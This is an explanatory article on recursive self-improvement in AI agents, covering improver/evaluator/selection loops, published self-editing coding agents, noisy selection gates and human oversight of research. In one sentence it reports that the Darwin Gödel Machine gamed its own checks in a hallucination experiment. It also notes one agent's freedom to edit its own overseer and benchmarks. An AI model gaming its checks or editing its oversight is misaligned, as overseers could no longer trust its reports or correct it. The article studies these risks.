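# Levels of Self-Improvement in AI: Agents, the Processes That Improve Them, and the Level That Stays Fixed

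## The levels of self-improvement and their terms

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means that an AI system helps produce a better version of itself or of its output. The system is now usually an agent, which is a program that carries out tasks using a language model and the code, prompts, tools and memory around it. Everything in the agent except the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) is its scaffold. A scaffold is text and code, so an agent can read and edit its own, and much current research involves letting it do so. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors, but the literature is mostly new. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026.

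Chen, Wang and Qu also complain about the vocabulary, with reason. "Self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" each name a mechanism, but people use these mechanisms for very different goals. A model that fixes an error in its draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase both count as self-improving in this vocabulary, so we need a layered description to distinguish them.

Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in a company's software. It wastes effort opening files at random, so it writes itself a search tool and keeps it. Some weeks later, its engineers replace the test suite they use to decide which changes to the agent to keep. Later still, a program rewrites the procedure that proposes those changes.

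The search tool is a change at the object level, which takes in whatever the agent uses to do its tasks: tools, strategies, memory, scaffold or weights. The new test suite is a change at the process level, meaning the procedure by which someone or something proposes, tests and accepts changes to the agent. The new recipe for proposals also belongs to the process level. If it makes later changes to the agent better or cheaper, it is a meta-improvement. (The new test suite could be one too, on the same condition.)

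### One step of the loop

Four letters cover the moving parts. A is the agent. M is the improver, the person, program or agent that proposes changes to A. E is the evaluator, whatever scores an agent: a test suite, a metric, a model acting as judge, or a person. S is the selection rule, which decides which scored variants to keep or build on. One step of improvement then runs:

A′ = M(A, past results); E scores A′; S keeps A′ or drops it.

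Suppose A passes 120 of 200 tests. M goes through the logs of the 80 failures, finds that in many of them the agent never opened the right file, and proposes A′, a version with a search tool. A′ passes 131 tests. If S is the rule "keep a variant that passes more tests than its parent", A′ becomes the new A for the next step. The agent's work on bugs is the inner loop, and the series of steps that changes the agent is the outer loop. S can be less greedy. *Dalek* (2026) describes a system like this, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent edits its own code to produce descendants and the rule picks parents from an archive by their performance and by how many descendants they already have.

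Some corrections leave all four letters unchanged. For example, an agent may reread a patch and repair it before submission, but start on the next bug unchanged. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A reminder that applies only to the current submission is a temporary adjustment. An instruction to run tests first, if the agent retains it, changes how it handles later tasks and potentially the experience from which it will learn. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models in use. Extra computation on a question typically has no lasting effect after the model answers, whereas learning from feedback changes the model's state for later questions.

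At the object level, only A may change. At the process level, M, E and S may change. A meta-improvement can also change any of these three, but it must improve the quality or reduce the cost of later versions of A. Other papers draw nearly the same distinctions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes task-local corrections (which change none of the four components), persistent changes to retained state (A), structural changes to the improver (M) and criterion changes to the evaluator (E). *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) separates changes to one answer, to a reusable component, and to the mechanism that generates later changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) reserves the phrase "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate (M), evaluate (E) or admit (S) future updates.

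A system that is allowed to edit M may not improve it, as Chen and colleagues stress in their October audit. Results from STOP, a 2024 system that applies a program-improving program to its own code, support this. *Dalek* reports that STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 as the underlying model but fell with weaker models.

A better agent also doesn't prove a better improver. Suppose the rewritten procedure, M′, takes the coding agent from 131 tests to 150. That is a gain of 19 tests, compared with 11 for M, but M′ started from a different agent, which may have been easier to improve, and it may have had more computing time or more luck. A fair comparison gives M and M′ the same starting agent and the same budget, then scores both successors on a held-out test, whose tasks or answers neither the agent nor its improver sees during the run. Chen and colleagues call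 this a swap test. In their reading of 114 studies, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, and only 4 of those compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget. So the evidence for most claims of meta-improvement so far could have another explanation.

### What changes, and who changes it

The word "self-improvement" conflates two questions, which part of the system changes and who or what changes it. The answers vary independently. Adding a search tool is an object-level change whether an engineer, a script or the agent writes the tool, and any of the three could also change every other part of the loop.

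| What changes | People | Ordinary software | An AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object level: A | An engineer writes the search tool | A script tries many search settings and keeps the fastest | The agent writes the search tool |
| Process level: E or S | Engineers replace the test suite | A script removes tests that pass and fail at random | A model writes new tests |
| Process level: M | An engineer rewrites the prompt that asks for proposals | An optimiser tunes how many proposals M makes per round | A model rewrites the code of M |

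Real projects mix the columns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself, because AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can share the loop. Anyone who calls such a loop autonomous therefore has to state how much of the work people do and at which stages.

Published figures often cover only one of the questions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, "leading" means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The figure measures a move from the first column of the table to the last, but it does not show how the work divides between work on the next model's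 abilities and work on the company's methods for building models.

### Three classifications

Roman Yampolskiy proposed three levels in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes them with examples. Self-modification changes a system's code without necessarily improving its performance, as when a polymorphic virus rewrites itself. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework, with diminishing returns. The paper's example is neural architecture search, in which software tries out network designs. Strong self-improvement raises the system's capacity to improve. In terms of the four letters, the virus changes A without using any score, weak self-improvement finds a better A while M stays constant, and strong self-improvement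 requires a better M.

Zhang and colleagues place almost all current language-model agents at the weak level and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. They also sort systems by the layer that changes: prompts, memory and skills, weights, or scaffold code. Changing a deeper layer does not necessarily put a system at a higher level. Replacing the weights is a far more drastic edit than replacing the prompt, but both are changes to A unless the part that changes also does the improving.

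The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues uses two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), its policy through training (340), its evaluator (318), or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The deployment and training categories correspond roughly to A, the evaluator is E, and automated research comes closest to M. The second axis, loop closure, is about who validates an improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may do the scoring while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review.

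Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle position, where a human auditor oversees an automatic signal. The counts are approximate because the sample leans towards recent work and the classification relied on keyword rules and a single annotator, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. The loop-closure axis leaves out who writes the changes. An AI that writes every proposal and waits for an engineer to approve each one counts as human-in-the-loop, and so does an engineer who writes the changes with some AI assistance.

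The newest of the three is a scale of five levels from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which Duan and colleagues uploaded on 10 September 2026. The group includes researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at first only executes improvement procedures that human engineers designed. Next it chooses how to upgrade itself. In later stages it determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment, and in the final stage it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls the first three levels improvement execution, strategy choice and experience acquisition, and the fifth improvement of the improver.

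Most steps up the scale change the answer to the "who" question. An AI that picks its own upgrade strategy has taken over work that engineers used to do inside M, but the method for improving agents need not have got any better. Only the top level requires the method itself to improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore treats the scale as a measure of autonomy and considers the strength of the evidence for improvement separately. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, says the paper, which has not been peer reviewed, describes "a gradual handover of responsibility rather than a single moment". If the handover is gradual, there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

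### What counts as recursive

The classifications disagree about what counts as "recursive". For example, they disagree about whether the term applies when the coding agent runs for a hundred rounds and gains tools, a better prompt and a long memory, while M, E and S stay as the engineers left them.

This is recursion in the plainest sense of the word, because every round starts from the agent that the previous round produced. A recursive function takes its output as an input, as Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Bai and colleagues use the term in much the same way. In their system, a language model writes a manipulation skill for a robot, runs it in simulation, reads the evidence and revises the skill. They state that the recursion is over the skill and not over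 its author, whose weights, prompts, tools and diagnostic procedure stay fixed for the whole run. Repairing the previous version beat rewriting from scratch in 8 of 8 controlled campaigns, though the margin shrank to 5 against 3 once the comparison allowed for picking the best of several attempts. But 5 of the 7 skills that they froze came from a first draft that already met the targets, so most of the finished skills didn't need recursion.

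Under Yampolskiy's scheme, the hundred rounds are weak self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, they count as "self-evolution", because the paper reserves "recursive" for cases in which the improver changes too. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is stricter still and counts a revision of the improvement procedure as recursive gain only if the revised procedure produces better subsequent improvements than its predecessor under matched conditions.

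If M changes as well, and M′ wins the swap test while the engineers' benchmark stays in place as E, that is enough for Yampolskiy's strong level. Under the definition in the July survey by Chen and colleagues, the system is still not open-ended, because open-ended recursive self-improvement has no fixed external anchor, and a benchmark that the system cannot touch is such an anchor. This disagreement matters most for safety, because people can keep control of what counts as better when a system meets the strong definition, but they have lost that control when it meets the survey's.

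Companies define the term by who does the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not yet reached that point. Mint reports that other developers count any feedback from AI on improving models. That standard was met years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the same article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

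The most useful definition falls between these. From here on, recursive self-improvement means improvement that also raises the capacity to produce further improvement. This definition doesn't specify who runs the loop. It also covers a coding agent that acts as its own improver, a case that the separate letters A and M can hide. The search tool that helps such an agent find bugs may also help it find the part of its scaffold that most needs rewriting, in which case an object-level change also improves M. An agent that can read and change its own code, including the part that makes the changes, is self-referential, and A and M then refer to the same program.

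Handing a letter over to software expands what the system can edit, but a limit remains. While engineers control M, E and S, the system can edit only A. Once software takes over M, something has to improve the improver, which starts a regress. If E becomes editable too, the meaning of "better" can drift from one generation to the next; Zittrain suggests that refining the current definition may be one of the jobs people give each new AI. Even a system that could rewrite all four letters would run on machines it did not build. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that talk of AI generating better AI by itself is "nonsense" unless the system can also enhance its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

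The fixed level of an improving system is the part that nothing inside the system changes during the run. In the coding agent's first month, nearly everything was fixed. As more of the letters become editable, what stays fixed?

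## How an agent changes its own tools and strategies

An agent can change much about itself even while engineers control M, E and S. In two 2025 experiments, coding agents more than doubled their benchmark scores by rewriting their own code, while the underlying model stayed the same.

### One cycle, step by step

For the coding agent that gave itself a search tool, the cycle starts with a batch of tasks. While the agent works through them, the surrounding software logs every file the agent opens, every command it runs and every test result. Language models choose their output partly at random, so an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Careful experiments repeat each task for this reason. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, runs every task five times.

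Next, the improver reads the logs of the failures and guesses at a cause. The guess can be wrong. For example, if the agent failed 30 tasks without ever opening the right file, the logs don't show whether it would have understood that file.

The improver then proposes an edit. Adding a search tool could help the agent in any codebase, but adding a note that a bug is on line 212 of a particular file helps only with a task it has already seen. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate model checks each proposed edit for leaked answers and bloated prompts before the edited agent takes any test.

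Finally, the edited agent takes the test, and the selection rule keeps or discards the edit. The rule in *HarnessEvolve* has two conditions. With Acc for the share of tasks solved, the first is:

Acc(edited agent, current batch) − Acc(current agent, current batch) ≥ δ

The second condition is that the edited agent must score no more than ε below the current one on each of the last few batches. δ sets the minimum gain on the new batch, and ε limits the loss of older abilities. For example, if δ is 0.04 and ε is 0.02, an edit that raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 on the new batch meets the first condition. If the same edit lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65 on one of the earlier batches, it fails the second, and the agent goes back to its previous version. If an edit meets both conditions, the next cycle starts from the edited agent.

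### Where the agent can store an edit

The same lesson can go in several places. "Run the tests before submitting" could be a line in the prompt, a script the agent calls, a step the scaffold requires on every task, or a habit that training puts into the weights. The choice affects how long the lesson lasts and how hard it is to remove.

An edit to an agent's prompts or memory changes text, and it lasts as long as that text is inserted into later tasks. Someone can undo the edit by deleting the line or restoring an older copy of the file. Deleting a bad note may not remove all of its effects, because the agent may have written other notes that build on it. A stored note may also have no effect. In one run reported in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), the agent never invoked the memory package from the fourth round.

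Skills and tools are procedures or small programs that the agent can call by name. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent that changes its tools while it works on a software problem. A new tool outlasts the task only if it is saved. Removing a tool means deleting its file and every instruction that mentions it, or the agent may keep trying to call it.

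The scaffold's code controls the order of steps, the retries and what the model reads. Edits to it usually persist in a repository, where version control can restore any earlier state. Gödel Agent, in the same survey, is an exception. It replaces functions inside the running program, so its changes disappear when the program stops unless something writes them to disk. Unlike a bad note, a bad scaffold edit can break the code the agent uses to make edits, and then only something outside the agent can repair it.

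Changes to a model's weights are the hardest to undo. Some methods in the survey by Niu and colleagues train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model, and removing the adapter restores the original. A full update overwrites the original weights. The only reliable way to undo it is to restore a saved copy, which also discards everything else the model has learned since, because a single lesson can't be deleted from the weights like a line from a file. None of the three systems below changes its weights, so restoring files undoes any of their edits.

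### Three agents that edit themselves

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open and overwrite files, run commands and delegate to sub-agents. In each of 15 rounds, the best version so far looked through an archive of earlier versions and their results, chose an improvement and wrote it into the code. Agent and improver are therefore the same program. "Best" means the highest utility:

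U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost and time count only up to those limits, and a timeout halves U. Saving $2 or one minute per problem raises U as much as scoring 10 percentage points higher.

The main test was a random subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent's score rose from 17% to 53%. It replaced its clumsy overwrite tool with tools that edit a few lines at a time. In round 9 it added a program that finds where a piece of code defines a given name, and the score went from 27% to 47%. But the score was back at 27% in round 13, just before its peak of 53% in round 14. Chance moves a 50-task score by several points, so the peak somewhat overstates the improvement. The average score was 17.5% for the first four versions and 44.6% for the last seven, so most of the gain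 remains when scores are averaged. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, rose much less, from 65% to 71%.

Always building on the best version can trap the search, because a useful change sometimes lowers the score at first. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dealt with this by keeping an archive of every variant that could still edit code, including variants that scored worse than their parents. Each of the 80 iterations draws a parent from this archive with a probability proportional to

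w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the variant solves and n is the number of its working children. A variant that solves 50% and already has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while an untried variant that solves only 30% gets 0.12. The weaker one is thus slightly more likely to become the next parent.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent agent failed and proposes one improvement, written as a bug report. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent. The new agent takes 10 tasks to check that it still works, then 50 more. On SWE-bench, agents that solve more than 40% and rank in the archive's top two take another 140. About half of the new agents (51.3%) could still edit a codebase, and the system discarded the rest. A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

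Over the run, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agent learned to view files by line range, to replace exact strings instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and let another model choose among them. The archive seems to have mattered a great deal. A version that always modified its latest working version reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench, and one that always picked the top scorer reached 39.7%. Even a sensible change had to be implemented well. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, point out that two variants both aimed at finer-grained file editing, yet one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

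The evidence is mixed on whether these edits help with other benchmarks and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, against 14.2% for the original agent. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5% of a 200-task SWE-bench sample, against 19.0% for the original with the same model. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, did little better than the original when run with other models. It scored 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality, but gains of about one point are too small to support that.

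The third system, RSEA, edits text rather than code (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026, *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*). It puts three layers of text in front of each task: a strategy layer with a short general instruction, a skills layer with reusable rules, and a playbook of step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. In each generation, the agent attempts one set of tasks, and the same model reads the results and rewrites all three layers. RSEA then tests the new text on a separate validation set. If it scores at least as well there as the current text, the next generation starts from it. RSEA's final output is the text with the best score, and a new text must strictly beat the previous best to replace it. This comparison includes the empty text, so RSEA returns the original agent if no rewrite beats it.

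On ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text simulation, success rose from 64.6% to 69.3% with a small open model. Much of the gain came from simple rules. One evolved skill was an instruction to use the desk lamp before examining an object, and success on "examine" tasks rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. Success on cleaning tasks fell from 80.0% to 73.5%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, every rewrite lowered the validation score, so RSEA kept the empty text. Its test score of 0.437 and the original agent's 0.429 therefore come from two runs of the same agent.

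The SWE-bench scores should be read with caution because the benchmark's publisher has since retired it as a measure of leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data and partly because many tests were faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, which comes to about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". A rise from 20% to 50% within one run is still evidence of improvement, since the model and the benchmark stayed the same, but it doesn't show what today's agents can do.

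### What stayed fixed

| | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | RSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could edit | Its codebase, including tools, prompts and the program that oversees it | Its codebase, including tools, prompts and workflow | Three layers of text |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks and evaluator | Fixed benchmarks and utility formula | Fixed benchmark tests | Fixed tasks and scoring |
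| Selection rule | Build on the highest utility so far | Keep every variant that can edit code; draw parents by score and number of children | Accept no drop on validation; return only a strict improvement |
| Improver | The best agent so far | The parent makes the edit, but a fixed step tells it what to edit | The same model, with instructions for rewriting |

Two entries in the table are less clear-cut than they appear. Robeyns and colleagues placed two of their benchmarks, one for editing files and one for navigating code, inside the agent's own codebase, which it could edit, so these were less clearly out of its reach than the public benchmarks. Their overseer, a second model process that monitors the agent and can cancel its work, was also less clearly out of reach, because they list oversight among the things the agent was free to improve.

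The other is the instruction step in the Darwin Gödel Machine. People wrote the prompt for o1, which requires one detailed plan for improving the agent's general coding ability, warns against details that apply to a single repository, and bans a certain kind of loop. A descendant can become much better at carrying out o1's instructions, but it cannot change how the system produces them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify this step as the bottleneck and make it editable.

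The prompt also gives the improver the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so the main SWE-bench score is not a held-out test score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no hard-coded solutions in these runs, but the system did game its own checks in a separate experiment on hallucination.

### How a noisy gate makes progress out of nothing

Even an honest improver can appear to succeed when it has achieved nothing. Suppose it produces 80 variants of an agent, and every one has the same true pass rate as the original, 0.30. Each variant takes a test of 50 tasks. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its error from luck, is

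√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.065.

About two-thirds of the variants will score between roughly 0.24 and 0.36. But the gate picks out the best score, and the largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

0.30 + 2.4 × 0.065 ≈ 0.46.

That is 23 tasks out of 50 instead of 15. A chart of the best score so far would rise from about 0.30 to about 0.46 over the run, and nobody could tell from it that nothing had improved.

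The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the variants share the same 50 tasks, and most of these are trivial or impossible for all of them, chance affects their scores less and the inflation is smaller. But real improvers can also fit their edits to the tasks they have seen, which inflates the score further.

Testing the winner on 200 tasks that were not used in the run exposes the problem. Its expected score is still 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.032, so it will very likely score between 0.24 and 0.36. An agent whose true success rate had risen to 0.46 would score about 0.46 on the new tasks too. The original agent should take the same 200 tasks, in case they are easier or harder than the first 50.

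The test works only if its scores play no part in choosing a variant. If all 80 variants took the 200 tasks and the gate chose the best, the winner's expected score would be about 0.38, still well above its true score. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a cleaner arrangement, in which half of the tasks supply all the evidence for proposing changes, selecting among them and deciding when to stop. The agents that propose changes never receive the scores or logs from the other half.

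RSEA's validation set is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The rewriting model never reads those tasks, but the selection rule uses their scores in every generation. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service in a shop, the best validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 over the generations. On separate test tasks, RSEA scored 40.0%, against 41.7% for the agent without any evolved text. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the model already following most of the evolved advice. The same pattern would appear if the evolved text had scored well on a small validation set by chance. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate guarantees safety only on the validation tasks, and that when there are few of them, it doesn't guarantee safety on every test.

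They also ran RSEA on ALFWorld without a separate split, so the gate scored each rewrite on the tasks the rewriter had just read. The agent scored 100% on those tasks but 66.7% on the test set, compared with 67.3% on the test set when the gate used a separate split. The separate split gave a much more accurate estimate of performance but hardly improved the agent on this benchmark. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting its notes without a gate, provides a stronger argument for having one. It did slightly better than RSEA on ALFWorld but scored 0.136 on WebShop, less than a third of the plain agent's score.

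The Darwin Gödel Machine is a milder case. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the search used and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Roughly 7 points of the apparent 24-point gain did not carry over to the full benchmark, but most of the improvement was real, unlike in the worked example. The drop on unseen tasks alone was probably larger, because the full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks.

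Noise can also make a gate reject good edits. If a lucky variant scores 0.46 and becomes the one to beat, a better variant with a true rate of 0.36 will outscore it on a 50-task test only about one time in twenty. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, every edit that the gate rejected had a measured effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and three of those edits later proved to be improvements on held-out tasks. A larger test reduces both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but it costs more. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

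### Why the gains level off

Return to the coding agent that passes 120 of 200 tests. Suppose that better tools or instructions could fix 55 of its 80 failures, while the other 25 are beyond the underlying model. Suppose also that the improver fixes a fifth of the remaining fixable failures in each round. The first round gains 11 tests, and later rounds gain about 9, 7 and 6. After ten rounds the agent passes about 169 tests, and it can never pass more than 175. In general, with F fixable failures and a fraction q fixed per round, round k gains

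q × F × (1 − q)^(k−1),

and the gains add up to F however long the run lasts.

The improver is exactly as good in round ten as in round one, but it has less left to fix. Real improvers probably do worse than this, because they tend to find the most common failures first and may never diagnose some of the others. The gate adds a further difficulty. The standard error on 200 tests is about 6 tests here, so by the fourth round a typical gain is no larger than the noise. (Comparing both versions on the same tests reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.)

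The most direct evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, so its descendants solved tasks but never served as improvers. Its gains came early and tapered off quickly, and it finished at 39.0% on SWE-bench, against 50.0% for the full system. The fixed improver also produced working agents less often, 32.5% of the time against 51.3%. This fits the explanation that better coding agents make better improvers, but the budgets were unequal, at about $22,000 per run for the full system and $10,000 for the fixed version. On Polyglot, the full system scored 38.0% and the fixed version 28.0%, a difference of only five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score is less likely to be luck, but the fixed version has only a single score.

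Shorter runs with other agents show a similar pattern. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) tested an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. Its average success rate over five runs on 40 test tasks rose from 66.0% to 80.0%. But all accepted changes came from the first two rounds, and the gate rejected the third round as overfitting. In the experiment with the false rejections, one of the three memory-evolution runs reached a plateau, and another improved for two rounds and then got worse.

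The ceiling remains even when the agent is its own improver. The Self-Improving Coding Agent edited itself from the start, and after reaching 47% in round 9 it gained only a few more points by round 15. It barely improved when Robeyns and colleagues tried it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where the starting system already averaged 76%. Its reasoning sub-agent ran on o3-mini, which scores 87% and 79% on the two tests without any scaffold, and they suspect that some of the added components interrupted the model's reasoning. In the formula, a better improver raises q, but F rises only when the improver can edit something new, such as the model's weights.

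## How people and infrastructure change the improvement process

An agent that can edit only its own scaffold eventually runs out of failures that scaffold edits can fix. Its engineers can make further improvement possible by putting a stronger model under the scaffold, writing tests that expose previously uncounted failures, or paying for larger test runs that can distinguish small gains from noise. Changing the model is an object-level change, even when people make it, but new tests and larger test runs change the process level.

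### Engelbart's three activities

Organisations had a process level long before language models existed. The engineer Douglas Engelbart described it in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992) using three kinds of activity. A activities are the ordinary business, such as designing and selling a product. B activities improve how people do A, for example by giving the designers better software. C activities improve how people do B. If a company buys new software every year and half of it goes unused, finding out why and changing how the company chooses software are C activities.

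For the coding agent with the search tool, fixing bugs is an A activity, adding the tool is a B activity, and replacing the test suite used to decide which changes to keep is a C activity. (Engelbart's A is a kind of work, not the agent A in the formula for one step of improvement.) B therefore corresponds to changes at the object level and C to changes at the process level, which are meta-improvements when they succeed.

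Suppose the engineers try 20 changes to the agent each month and 4 are good enough to keep. One B activity adds one good change. A C activity that raises the monthly count from 4 to 5, say through better diagnosis of failures, adds one good change every month for as long as it works. But C is easy to neglect because its benefit comes late and through other people's projects.

Engelbart thought organisations could share their C activities, even with competitors, because this work is far removed from the products they compete on. This reasoning applies poorly to AI companies, since a method for making better models is nearly the product itself. Anthropic withheld details of what was speeding up its research because, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, they were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating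 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### What people still decide

People at AI companies set the objectives, choose the evaluations, divide up the computing budget, judge which results to trust, and decide when to release a model or stop work on it. Anthropic compares these responsibilities to the stages of an engineer's career. A new employee gets a specific task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve the team's time. Anthropic says Claude can now carry out well-specified tasks and often find its own method, but still has large gaps in its judgement about goals.

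Setting an objective includes deciding how to weigh competing goals. Robeyns and colleagues did this when they wrote the Self-Improving Coding Agent's utility formula, which fixed the relative weights of score, cost and time for the whole run.

Agents can do much of the research while people still set the objective, as an experiment from April 2026 shows. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the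 problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The score did not measure transfer, so someone had to decide to test it separately.

With a limited computing budget, engineers have to make some choices that they can't settle using test scores. Suppose the coding agent's engineers have enough compute for 4,000 test runs. They could test 80 variants on 50 tasks each, or 20 variants on 200 tasks each. The longer test halves the standard error of each score but leaves a quarter as many variants to choose from. Which is better depends on how often the improver produces a good variant and how large the gains are, and the engineers have to guess both before the run.

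A company makes the same kind of choice when it decides how much computing power to devote to making models safe. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% in the part of that research that AI drives. Anthropic cautions that these shares are imperfect measures of priorities, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as training a large model. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company publishes the split partly because computing power is among the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify.

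Judging results and choosing the next step may be moving to AI as well. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher took an unproductive detour. Claude models were given only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

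The selection of moments favours the models, since each one was a moment at which the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, and a fraction f of all decisions are detours, the model would win half of all comparisons when

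0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) = 0.50,

which gives f ≈ 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong at about two-thirds of their decision points before the model's suggestions were better overall. The trend from 51% to 64% is still informative, because the selection of moments was the same for both models.

### What infrastructure does with those decisions

Nobody at a large company looks at every change. Software applies rules that people wrote in advance, and most changes need no human approval.

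When an engineer or an agent submits a change to the code, a version control system records which lines differ from the current version and who changed them. A server then runs the automated tests. A regression gate compares the results with those of the current version and blocks the change if it breaks something that used to work. If the change passes and any required reviewer approves it, the system merges it into the shared codebase. Many companies release the new version to a small share of users first. If errors rise above a set limit, the software restores the previous version (a rollback).

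These rules can be hard to get right, even when the tests are good. Suppose a regression gate covers 40 test suites and blocks a change when any suite's score falls by more than chance would cause one time in 20. If the suites are independent, the gate blocks a completely harmless change with probability

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Engineers would soon learn to ignore a gate like that or to rerun it until it passed. They could instead block only drops so large that chance would cause them one time in 1,000, which cuts the false-alarm rate to about 4%. But a drop would then have to reach about 3.1 standard errors, rather than 1.6, to trigger the gate, so a change could do nearly twice as much damage to a suite and still get through. People choose between more false alarms and more missed regressions when they set the threshold, and the gate then applies that threshold thousands of times.

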